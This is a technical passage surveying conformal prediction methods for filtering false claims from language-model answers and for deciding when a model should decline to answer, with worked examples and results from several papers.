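The same reasoning applies to every other rare question. The filter can do no better than ignore the calibration data and randomly delete the whole answer nine times in ten, leaving it unchanged otherwise. Strictly, the theorem covers only questions with zero probability of recurring, but the argument holds approximately for any question that comes up much less often than once in n cases. Vovk points out that the problem does not arise for questions that come up often enough to have their own calibration data.

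As a compromise, Barber and colleagues asked for coverage of at least 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases, without naming the groups. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if the developer sets the overall error target to αδ, because of the limit on group error rates described above. For example, keeping the error rate to at most 10% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions would require an overall target of 1%, and the filter would have to delete many more claims. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better, measured by the expected width of prediction intervals. A useful conditional guarantee therefore has to be limited to groups or features that someone chooses in advance.

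### Thresholds that depend on the question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question and answer, such as the answer's length or how well known its subject is. Write X for these features, and let C be 1 if the filtered answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Coverage is exactly 1−α at every value of X if and only if

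E[f(X) · (C − (1−α))] = 0 for every function f.

Each function f assigns weights to the questions, and the equation means that average coverage under those weights is 1−α. The previous section described why meeting it for every f is impossible, so Cherian and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, every question has the same weight and the result is the marginal guarantee. Adding a function that equals 1 for questions about obscure people and 0 for all others makes coverage on questions about obscure people equal to 1−α as well. Groups can overlap, so a question can be both medical and about an obscure person.

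The software finds the threshold by *quantile regression*, which fits a curve that a chosen fraction of the data should lie below. The penalty per unit of distance is 1−α when an answer's calibration score is above the curve and α when it is below. At α = 0.1, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best-fitting curve has about nine tenths of the scores below it.

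The fit must also include the new answer, for the same reason that the ranking argument counts n+1 cases. The new answer's calibration score is unknown, so the method considers each possible value s, fits the curve with s included, and sets the threshold to the largest s that is not above the resulting curve. This can make coverage slightly higher than the target, so Cherian and colleagues add randomness to make the equation hold exactly.

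The researchers tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and measured each person's fame by their page's views in January 2023. An automated checker labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The claim scores were only weakly related to the truth, so the researchers counted a biography as acceptable if at most three false claims remained after filtering.

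With a single threshold, coverage varied with the subject's popularity and was substantially lower for people who were probably rare in the model's training data. Making the threshold depend on page views brought coverage close to the target at every level of popularity, because the filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about little-known ones. The theorem did not guarantee this coverage within each band of popularity, because the threshold was a cubic function of page views, so the evidence for it is empirical.

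Such an experiment needs a lot of data. People with fewer than 100 page views made up 1.5% of the dataset, or about 90 of the 5,890 calibration biographies. A random calibration set of 50 would usually contain one such person or none.

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) compared ordinary and group-based calibration on biographies written by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Calibrating for several groups at once brought coverage within groups closer to the target for both models and all three claim scores. This improvement was smaller than the improvement for the probabilities of individual claims, possibly because the calibration set for whole biographies was smaller. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines group calibration with a claim score from several models, mainly to keep more text.

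### An error rate that varies with the question

A fixed target can leave some answers almost empty. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a 90% target for the probability of correctness deleted nearly the whole reply. Their second method adjusts the target for each question. They aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, and lowering the target to 63% for the shingles question kept almost the entire reply.

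To choose the target, they run the filter at many error rates on a separate set of labelled answers. For each answer, they record the lowest error rate at and above which the filter keeps at least 70% of the claims, then fit a regression to predict this rate from the features. The user receives the filtered answer and the probability that it is correct.

The stated probabilities should be calibrated, like those in a good weather forecast. For example, among medical answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80% of being free of false claims, between 70% and 80% should be free of them. This holds for every group and probability band that the developer includes in the class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the stated probabilities have to match the true ones only on average. In a simulation of this case, Cherian and colleagues found no correlation between the stated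 and true probabilities.

On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. For the biographies, when the researchers allowed no false claims, the probability rarely exceeded 50%. A reader of such a biography gets most of the original text, with a warning that it is at least as likely as not to contain an error. The warning is useful, but the filter has done little to make the biography more reliable.

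Their other contribution, *conditional boosting*, improves the claim score. It weights and combines four existing scores: how often the claim recurs in other sampled answers, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked to judge the claim. An optimiser adjusts the weights to keep as many claims as possible. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, so Cherian and colleagues derived a formula for that change. They tune the weights on data not used for calibration, so the guarantee still holds.

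At a 90% target on medical questions, boosting raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, which was often written by a language model too. In a simulation with numerical data, tuning the score for marginal coverage alone sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but coverage was extremely poor for the most variable cases, so the optimiser should take the features into account.

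### Adaptive and set-valued methods from 2026

Cherian and colleagues' method requires someone to choose the groups or features. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the prompt instead. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network uses these numbers to predict how strict the filter needs to be. The software rescales the claim scores by this prediction, then calibrates a single threshold on the rescaled scores using labelled answers that were not used to train the network.

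The ranking argument works for any rescaling rule that the developer fixes before calibration, so the marginal guarantee would hold even if the network's predictions were useless. No theorem guarantees coverage for a particular prompt or category. The evidence for that is experimental, from answers in eight categories with labels by GPT-4o. With an 80% target, these were the shares of Gemma-3 12B's filtered answers without false claims:

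| Category | One threshold | Adaptive | Separate thresholds | Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% | 82% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% | 82% |

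Unlike the methods in the last two columns, the adaptive method did not need to know each question's category. It reduced the average distance from the target from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9, mostly by deleting more claims in some categories and fewer in others. The share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions. Its coverage varied more between random splits of the data than coverage with one threshold did. The adaptive method and the single threshold each deleted about 81% of the correct claims.

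Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, make the threshold depend on how difficult the question seems. Like Quach and colleagues' method, their Conditional Factuality Control returns a set of candidate answers that should include at least one correct answer. It keeps the candidates whose scores from a separate verifier model pass the threshold. On school mathematics problems, they measured difficulty by the verifier's average score across the candidates. They set the threshold with the same kind of quantile regression that Cherian and colleagues use, so the guarantee holds for a chosen class of functions of the features used to measure difficulty.

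One variant protects against an unlucky calibration set by aiming for a stricter target. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, its coverage with the calibration set used meets the original target. This coverage is still averaged over prompts, so it can fall below the target on hard ones.

Ye and colleagues set a 95% coverage target and sorted the mathematics problems into five groups by difficulty. In the worst group, a single threshold covered 79.9% of questions and the conditional method covered 88.5%, still well below the target. The conditional sets were also smaller, averaging 2.35 candidates instead of 4.73.

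The results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, were weaker. With an 80% target, the conditional method covered 76.2% of questions overall and 65.4% in the worse of two groups, compared with 65.1% in that group for a single threshold. One possible reason is that this version shortens each set after applying the threshold. The theorem does not account for this step, which can discard the only correct answer. The variant with the stricter target kept the full sets and covered 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse group, with 1.72 candidates per question instead of 1.21.

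## How much useful content survives the filter?

By the ranking argument, the guarantee is the same for a random claim score as for a perfect one, but filtering with a random score leaves very little text. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, three of them false, and the software gives each claim a random score between 0 and 1. The filtered answer is free of errors only if all three false claims score below the threshold t, which happens with probability t³. A 90% target therefore requires t³ = 0.9, or t ≈ 0.965, and only 3.5% of claims, true or false, score higher than that. The average answer keeps 0.7 of its 20 claims, and about half of the answers keep none.

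A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the filter could delete only false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto included such a score, taken directly from the labels, as an upper limit on what any real score could achieve.

A score can be accurate for most claims and still cause the filter to delete true ones. If one answer in eight contains a false claim that scored 0.99, a 90% target raises the threshold to 0.99. The filter then deletes true claims that scored 0.95, even from answers with no errors.

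*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) points out that the amount of text kept also depends on how many false claims the original answers contain. With one false claim per answer instead of three, even the random score would keep 10% of the claims. A developer can therefore keep more text by using a better model, giving it better sources, or improving the score.

### Where claim scores come from

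The score that takes the least compute is the model's stated confidence. Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 to split each answer into claims and rate each claim from 0 to 1 in the same request. Their prompt reserved 1 for obvious facts, such as the Earth being round, and 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The rating therefore partly measures how obscure a claim is, so a correct birthday could get a low score.

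Scoring claims by their agreement across repeated samples takes more computation, because the model has to answer the question five more times and GPT-4 has to check each claim against each new answer. Facts the model has learned tend to recur across answers, while invented details tend to change. Mohri and Hashimoto got their most promising results with this score, although it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

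*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several methods on biographies using Llama 3.3 70B. Scoring by repeated sampling took 3.3 seconds per biography, and asking for a stated probability took 1.2 seconds. A sampling method that builds a graph of the facts in each sample took 19.3 seconds.

*Entailment* scores come from a small language model that estimates whether a reference text supports each claim. This requires a suitable reference for every new question, so it works best in systems that already retrieve documents. Chen and colleagues tried comparing the claim with the whole document at once and with each sentence separately. In the strictest version, one contradicting sentence outweighs any number of supporting ones.

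Rehman and Yeh used a simpler comparison. For each retrieved passage, they multiplied its similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and took the highest product as the claim's score. Similarity is a weaker test than entailment. "Deimos is larger than Phobos" and "Phobos is larger than Deimos" contain the same words, so both would probably match a passage about equally well.

None of these scores controls the error rate without calibration. Noh and colleagues applied a repeated-sampling score with a fixed cut-off to biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The filter kept 97% of the claims, but only 12% of the filtered biographies were free of false claims.

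### What empty answers hide

If a filter empties 30 of 100 answers and 10 of the other 70 contain an error, the measured factuality is 90%, because an empty answer counts as correct. Among the 70 answers that still have text, the error rate is 14%.

The previous section's limit on a group's error rate, α/s, applies here too, with s as the share of answers that still have text. If a filter with a 90% target empties half the answers, up to 20% of the rest can contain an error. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the share of answers that still had any text at a 95% target ranged from 9.7% to 51.4%, depending on the model and dataset. At 9.7%, the guarantee allows errors in about half of the remaining answers.

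Rehman and Yeh reported the figures needed to separate the two effects, shown here for GPT-6 Luna at a 90% target. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. An answer is "fully supported" if the evidence supports every claim in it.

| Dataset | Fully supported before filtering | Answers with text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, counting empty answers | Fully supported, among answers with text |
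|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 80% | 62% | 91% | 89% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 51% | 36% | 92% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 74% | 70% | 92% | 89% |

On TriviaQA, the filter emptied a quarter of the answers, and the share of the remaining answers that were fully supported rose by only four percentage points. Much of the apparent improvement would have occurred without any claim score. For example, 35% of the unfiltered answers to Natural Questions contained an unsupported claim. Emptying as many of these answers at random as the filter did would have reduced this to 18%, while the filter reduced it to 8%.

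A slightly stricter target can leave far fewer answers with any text. On HotpotQA, 67% of answers kept some text at a 92.5% target, but only 36% did at a 95% target. With 30 calibration answers, this change moves the threshold from the second-largest calibration score to the largest.

At the 95% target, filtering left text in slightly more answers from Llama 3.1 8B than from GPT-6 Luna, a much larger model, on all three datasets. Llama's answers weren't necessarily better, because each model judged the claims in its own answers, and a more lenient judge would produce a lower threshold.

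### Measuring whether an answer is still useful

A filtered answer can be factual and non-empty but still fail to answer the question. In the astronomy example, the filter kept three true claims about Titan but deleted the length of its orbit. If the visitor had asked how long Titan takes to orbit Saturn, the filtered answer would have been useless to them.

Chen and colleagues measured several aspects of usefulness. Their *non-empty rate* is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and *power* is the average share of true claims that the filter keeps. *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question. They used GPT-5 nano to judge this by comparing each answer with a reference.

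A filtered answer can fail this last test because the filter deleted something essential or because the original answer was already insufficient. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues divide the number of sufficient answers after filtering by the number before filtering. If 80 of 100 original answers are sufficient and 60 remain so after filtering, sufficient correctness is 60%, but the conditional rate is 60/80, or 75%.

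Chen and colleagues used biographies of 601 people, 1,050 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. The reference for each question was a Wikipedia page for the biographies, background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano for the mathematics, and a passage from the dataset for Natural Questions. They assumed that every reference contained enough information to work out the answer, so they treated an empty answer as a failure.

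Even under these favourable conditions, every score tested kept few true claims at strict targets, and empty answers became common. At a 95% target, the conditional rate was at least as high as sufficient correctness for every model. This is always true, because the two rates have the same numerator and the conditional rate's denominator is no larger, so it doesn't support Chen and colleagues' inference that filtering largely preserves useful content. The gap between the two rates reflects only how often the original answers were inadequate. This was most noticeable on the mathematics problems and Natural Questions.

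No filter can fix an insufficient answer, so the references helped most when the model was writing its answer. On biographies of lesser-known people, Qwen3 4B with the right Wikipedia page gave sufficient answers about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

### Do better scores need bigger models?

Chen and colleagues compared scorer models from four families, with sizes from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Larger Llama models kept more true claims than smaller ones, but in the other families size didn't reliably help. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes did better than the larger ones.

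The form of the request mattered more consistently. Asking the scorer for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, presumably because a score with only two values does little to rank the claims. Averaging several responses and showing the scorer the reference also helped. Asking it to reason step by step or highlight its evidence did not reliably help.

An entailment model with only 184 million parameters matched or outperformed the language models' stated confidence on the biographies, but on the mathematics problems stated confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Entailment may have been less effective on the mathematics because a step in a calculation can follow from the background knowledge without appearing in it, while a biography's claims mostly restate sentences on the Wikipedia page.

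Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model reduces computation more than a hundredfold. Their estimates for a single pass are lower, at about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold compared with Qwen3 8B. Averaging five responses per claim, as they did when comparing scorers, would raise the savings to about 150-fold and 330-fold.

### Multiplying scores across claims

As the financial answers showed, longer answers are more likely to contain an error even when each claim is equally reliable. A threshold on individual claims does not account for length, so Noh and colleagues' method, Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI), applies the threshold to the claims as a group.

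MACI sorts an answer's claims from highest to lowest score and keeps them in that order, stopping before the product of the kept scores falls below the threshold. If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, this product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true.

The Titan claims scored 0.97, 0.91, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.64, so the running products are 0.97, 0.88, 0.76, 0.53 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, MACI keeps the first two claims. It also adds the third at random about two-thirds of the time, which lowers the probability that all the kept claims are true to exactly 80%.

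Real scores are not exact probabilities, so MACI still needs a calibration set. Ignoring the random step, an answer's calibration score is the running product at its highest-ranked false claim, because at any higher threshold the filter stops before that claim. For the Mars answer, this score is 0.96 × 0.83 × 0.62, or about 0.49. The usual ranking argument then gives the threshold, and the guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate or the claims are dependent. Like the group-based methods described earlier, MACI sets a separate threshold for each group of questions.

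According to the paper's appendix, the software starts with the least confident claims and multiplies one minus each score. This differs from the rule above, so the experiments may not test exactly that rule.

Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and MACI uses a weighted average of their estimates as the claim's score. Noh and colleagues found that one model often caught false claims that another missed. They choose the weights on separate labelled data to keep as few false claims as possible while retaining a set share of the true ones.

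They also prove a result about how the quality of the score affects retention. Let V be the mean squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and let Δ be the difference in retention between the two sets of scores at the same threshold. Then

Δ ≤ C · V^(β/(β+2)),

where C is a constant and β is larger when fewer claims have true probabilities close to the threshold. With β = 2, reducing V to a quarter halves the bound. The proof covers a simple fixed threshold on individual claims, so it supports the use of better scores but does not predict how much MACI itself will keep.

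For the experiments, Noh and colleagues drew 2,000 answers from each of three datasets and used 1,500 of them for calibration and tuning. These are the shares of claims kept at a 90% target:

| Dataset | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Questions written by experts | 13% | 17% | 15% |

At an 80% target, the single threshold kept only 2% of claims in Noh and colleagues' experiments, compared with about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies in Mohri and Hashimoto's. Noh and colleagues used answers from an older model and automated labels, so their comparison with Cherian and colleagues' method is more informative than their comparison with the single threshold. Even that comparison may overstate the advantage of Noh and colleagues' method, since Cherian and colleagues reported keeping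 39% of claims on medical questions at the same target with their boosted score.

On the expert questions, Cherian and colleagues' method kept slightly more text than MACI but reached only 85% coverage, below the target. It is also uncertain how much MACI kept, because Noh and colleagues report 15% overall but 21% or 22% in each of the three subject areas that make up the dataset, and these figures cannot all be right. At a 95% target, MACI kept 10% of the claims, and neither of the other methods reached the required coverage.

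To find out how much of the gain came from using three models, Noh and colleagues also ran MACI with the repeated-sampling score that the earlier methods used. They grouped the medical questions by their estimated risk of false claims, based on features such as the answer's length and its use of words like "always". At a 90% target, the shares of claims kept were:

| Estimated risk | Cherian and colleagues | MACI, same score | MACI, three models |
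|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 49% | 52% |
| Medium | 39% | 46% | 46% |
| High | 22% | 36% | 41% |

Most of the improvement came from multiplying the scores and calibrating by group. Having three models score every claim added at most five percentage points.

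## When should a model decline to answer instead of deleting claims?

If a user asks when Asaph Hall discovered the moons of Mars and the model replies "1877", a claim filter can only keep the answer or remove it. In *selective prediction*, a system assigns each whole answer a confidence score and declines to answer if the score is below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on a calibration set, which needs only one label per question when answers are short.

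### Two promises about wrong answers

A promise of "at most 10% errors" could mean that at most 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, or that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong. Suppose a model would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the developer can choose between these thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
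|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Lenient | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| Strict | 40 | 36 | 4 | 4% | 10% |

The lenient threshold meets a 10% error target over all questions, but one in six of the answers users see is wrong. Only the strict threshold meets the target among the answers given. The guarantee for claim filtering covers all questions, because an empty answer counts as correct.

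A system can meet the target over all questions without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a system that is wrong 30% of the time answered a random third of the questions, about 10% of all questions would get a wrong answer. But about 30% of the answers given would still be wrong, so meeting a lower error target for those answers requires a score that helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

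In *FactTest*, Nie, Hou and colleagues control a third quantity, the probability that the system accepts a given wrong answer as truthful. In the table, the strict threshold lets through 4 of the 30 wrong answers, or 13%. This figure doesn't show how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. If the model were wrong on 90 questions instead of 30, the same 13% would let through 12 wrong answers and at most 10 correct ones.

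Comparisons between systems can also mislead if the systems answer different shares of the questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might be just as accurate on its most confident 5%. The paper therefore compares error rates when systems answer the same share of questions.

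### Controlling errors over all questions

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For selective prediction, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a correct answer or declines. This loss qualifies because raising the threshold for answering can change it from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1.

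Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration question i at threshold λ, and B for the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. The method uses the lowest threshold at which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the system can give at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set, since (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.1.

The proof uses a hypothetical threshold that we could calculate if we also knew the loss on the new question. It is the lowest threshold at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. Under exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as high because we calculate it using the worst possible loss for the new question. A higher threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

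Like the marginal guarantee for claim filtering, this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as questions. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it was probably above 10% in almost half of the splits.

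In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to language models in a method called *conformal abstention*. Their system samples several answers to a question, has the model judge how similar they are in meaning, and declines to answer if too few match. Comparing meanings lets the system count "1877" and "in the year 1877" as agreement. This helps because a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer, leaving each one fairly improbable.

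Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also needed a similarity measure to label the answers, since they used software to check whether each one matched the reference. They treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity exceeded a cut-off, and showed how to set the cut-off by conformal prediction, with a guarantee on the accuracy of the matching.

### Controlling errors among the answers given

Conformal risk control does not directly limit the error rate among the answers given, because it requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, and this error rate can increase. If one of ten answers is wrong and the system withholds a correct one, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when losses can increase in this way, the expected loss under their method can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control for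 Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires stability, which roughly means that adding one more case to the calibration data must not change the loss much.

The usual solution is the calibration technique that Quach and colleagues used for sets of candidate answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests:

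1. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, the software supposes that the true error rate among the answers given is above α. It then calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few errors if that were so.
3. The software accepts thresholds with small enough p-values. It sets the cut-off so that the probability of accepting any threshold with an error rate above α is at most δ.
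4. The developer uses whichever accepted threshold answers the most questions.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and the system answers 100 of the calibration questions at some threshold. If its true error rate were 10%, it would make five or fewer errors with probability 5.8% and six or fewer with probability 11.7%. Since δ is 10%, the threshold passes with five errors but fails with six. A threshold with no errors needs at least 22 answers to pass, because 0.9²² is just under 10%.

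Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. Another is to test them in a fixed order, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. The second method doesn't require dividing δ, because it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

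As in Quach and colleagues' guarantee, the confidence level 1−δ applies to the draw of the calibration set. Conformal risk control has no δ because its guarantee averages over calibration sets. Learn then Test also needs i.i.d. data, not just exchangeable data. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) offers guarantees both over all questions and among the selected answers, including for errors that vary in severity.

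Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each threshold. They choose the most lenient threshold whose limit is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, they report that the target is unattainable. With 100 answers and δ = 10%, the simpler Hoeffding limit adds 10.7 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it exceeds a 10% target even if every answer is correct. The exact Clopper–Pearson limit stays within that target with up to five errors, as in the test above.

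Dong and Shinnou's theorem fixes K thresholds in advance and divides δ by K. It does not cover their printed algorithm, which uses the full δ for every threshold, takes the thresholds from the calibration data and continues after a failure. With 100 thresholds, dividing δ by K would raise the number of answers that an error-free system needs to certify a 10% target from 22 to 66.

### The minimum share of questions to decline

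If a model is often wrong, it must decline many questions however good its score is. Let μ be the error rate before selection, with each answer either right or wrong, and let p be the answer rate. If at most a fraction α of the answers given are wrong, they make up at most αp of all questions. The withheld answers make up 1−p of all questions, and at best every one of them is wrong. Together these must account for all the errors:

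μ ≤ αp + (1−p).

Rearranging gives the minimum abstention rate,

1−p ≥ (μ−α)/(1−α).

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends checking this limit before calibrating. For the model in the table, it is (0.3−0.1)/0.9, or about 22%. With the strict threshold, the model declines 60% of questions, because the score ranks many correct answers below wrong ones. A better score could close this gap, but only a more accurate model could lower the limit. If the 10% target applies to all questions, including declined ones, the minimum is slightly lower, at μ−α, or 20%.

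Long answers often have a high μ, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If 70% of long answers contain an error and α is 0.1, the system must withhold at least (0.7−0.1)/0.9, or two thirds, of them. Suppose each answer has 20 claims and each faulty answer has two false ones. Out of 100 answers, a perfect selector would withhold 67 faulty answers and lose the 1,206 true claims in them. A perfect claim filter would delete all 140 false claims and no true ones.

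Real claim filters also delete true claims, but they can still compare well with declining to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted about half the claims in GPT-4's biographies to make 80% of the biographies correct. If withheld answers count as correct, a system that could only give or withhold whole biographies would have to withhold at least 50–55% of them to reach 80%, even if its score perfectly separated correct biographies from incorrect ones. The filter removed about as much text with an imperfect score, and it left some text about most of the people.

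### How often can a system certify its error rate?

Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names, extracting data as JSON, and answering factual and multiple-choice questions. Up to six confidence scores per model and dataset gave 179 combinations. Kotte tested each combination at four targets up to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. A configuration counted as certified if the software found a threshold that met the target for the answers given, at 90% confidence over calibration sets.

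For most tasks, the minimum abstention rate was already high. These are averages over the five smaller models for a 10% target:

| Task | Error rate before selection | Minimum share declined |
|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 33% | 26% |
| TriviaQA | 44% | 38% |
| Multiple choice, science and mathematics | 52% | 46% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 78% |

Kotte compared three statistical tests. The simplest, based on the Hoeffding bound, certified 51 of the 716 configurations. A test that also used the variance of the errors certified 72, and one based on betting certified 80 (11%). The betting test starts with a stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the error rate is below the target, so the stake grows with good answers and shrinks with bad ones. If the true error rate were at or above the target, the stake would have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching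 10, so the test certifies a threshold when the stake reaches that level.

The better tests helped mainly where errors varied little. The betting test certified 72 of the 88 low-variance configurations, but only 8 of the other 628. Over five random splits of the data, the error rate on test questions exceeded the target in one of the betting test's 409 certified cases. The certificates apply only to questions like those in the calibration set, and Kotte found that thresholds usually failed on a different dataset.

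A looser target made certification only slightly more common. At a target of 40%, the best test certified 13% of the combinations for factual questions and 19% for multiple choice. Any configuration that could be certified by combining several scores could also be certified with a single score.

More accurate models would make certification easier. The average error rate fell from 49% for Qwen2.5 3B to 36% for Qwen2.5 14B, and current models with search do considerably better. If every answer with an unsupported claim counts as an error, Rehman and Yeh's results imply that GPT-6 Luna would have to abstain on at least about 6% of TriviaQA questions to meet a 10% target, but still 28% on Natural Questions.

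### Confident errors

How close a system comes to the minimum depends on how well its score identifies wrong answers. A common score is *semantic entropy*. To compute it, the system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If all the samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero and the system treats the answer as safe.

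Like the repeated-sampling score for claims, semantic entropy misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that many of Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers, both correct and wrong, had zero entropy. No entropy threshold can separate these answers, because they all have the same score. If 15% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, making the threshold stricter can't bring the error rate below 15% unless the system declines everything.

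Phillips and colleagues therefore trained a *correctness probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. They evaluated each score by the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84 for semantic entropy), but semantic entropy was better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81). Combining the two improved most results, but on the hardest medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its targets.

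On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B's error rates were well above strict targets when thresholds were based on entropy alone. Phillips and colleagues had chosen the thresholds by the observed error rate on the calibration data, without allowing for chance. Learn then Test would more likely have certified no threshold. A system with a poor score would then be safe, but only because it declined every question.

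A developer could instead train the model itself to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that many training schemes reward guessing because they give a mistake and a refusal the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. When both answered the same share of questions, the TruthRL model made fewer errors than the original model with a confidence threshold, because it answered more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% for a semantic entropy threshold.

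Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a separate threshold based on a probe. At matched answer rates, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, although TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. A separate threshold also suits conformal methods, which need a setting they can adjust. By contrast, TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining.

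### Questions that should not be answered

Sometimes a question rests on a false premise. If a user asks why Abraham Lincoln's family left Idaho, a good reply would correct the premise, but a model might instead describe the land disputes that led the family to leave Kentucky. Deleting claims would not fix this, because every remaining claim could be true while the user still believed that Lincoln came from Idaho.

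Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether confidence scores detect false premises in real questions from Reddit, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models' confidence in their answers was barely informative, scoring 0.50 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored at most 0.67. Probes of their internal activations scored 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words in the question.

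A prompt telling Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions made it challenge 74% of false premises, but also 57% of sound ones. When Wagner used this prompt only for questions that the probe flagged, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones.

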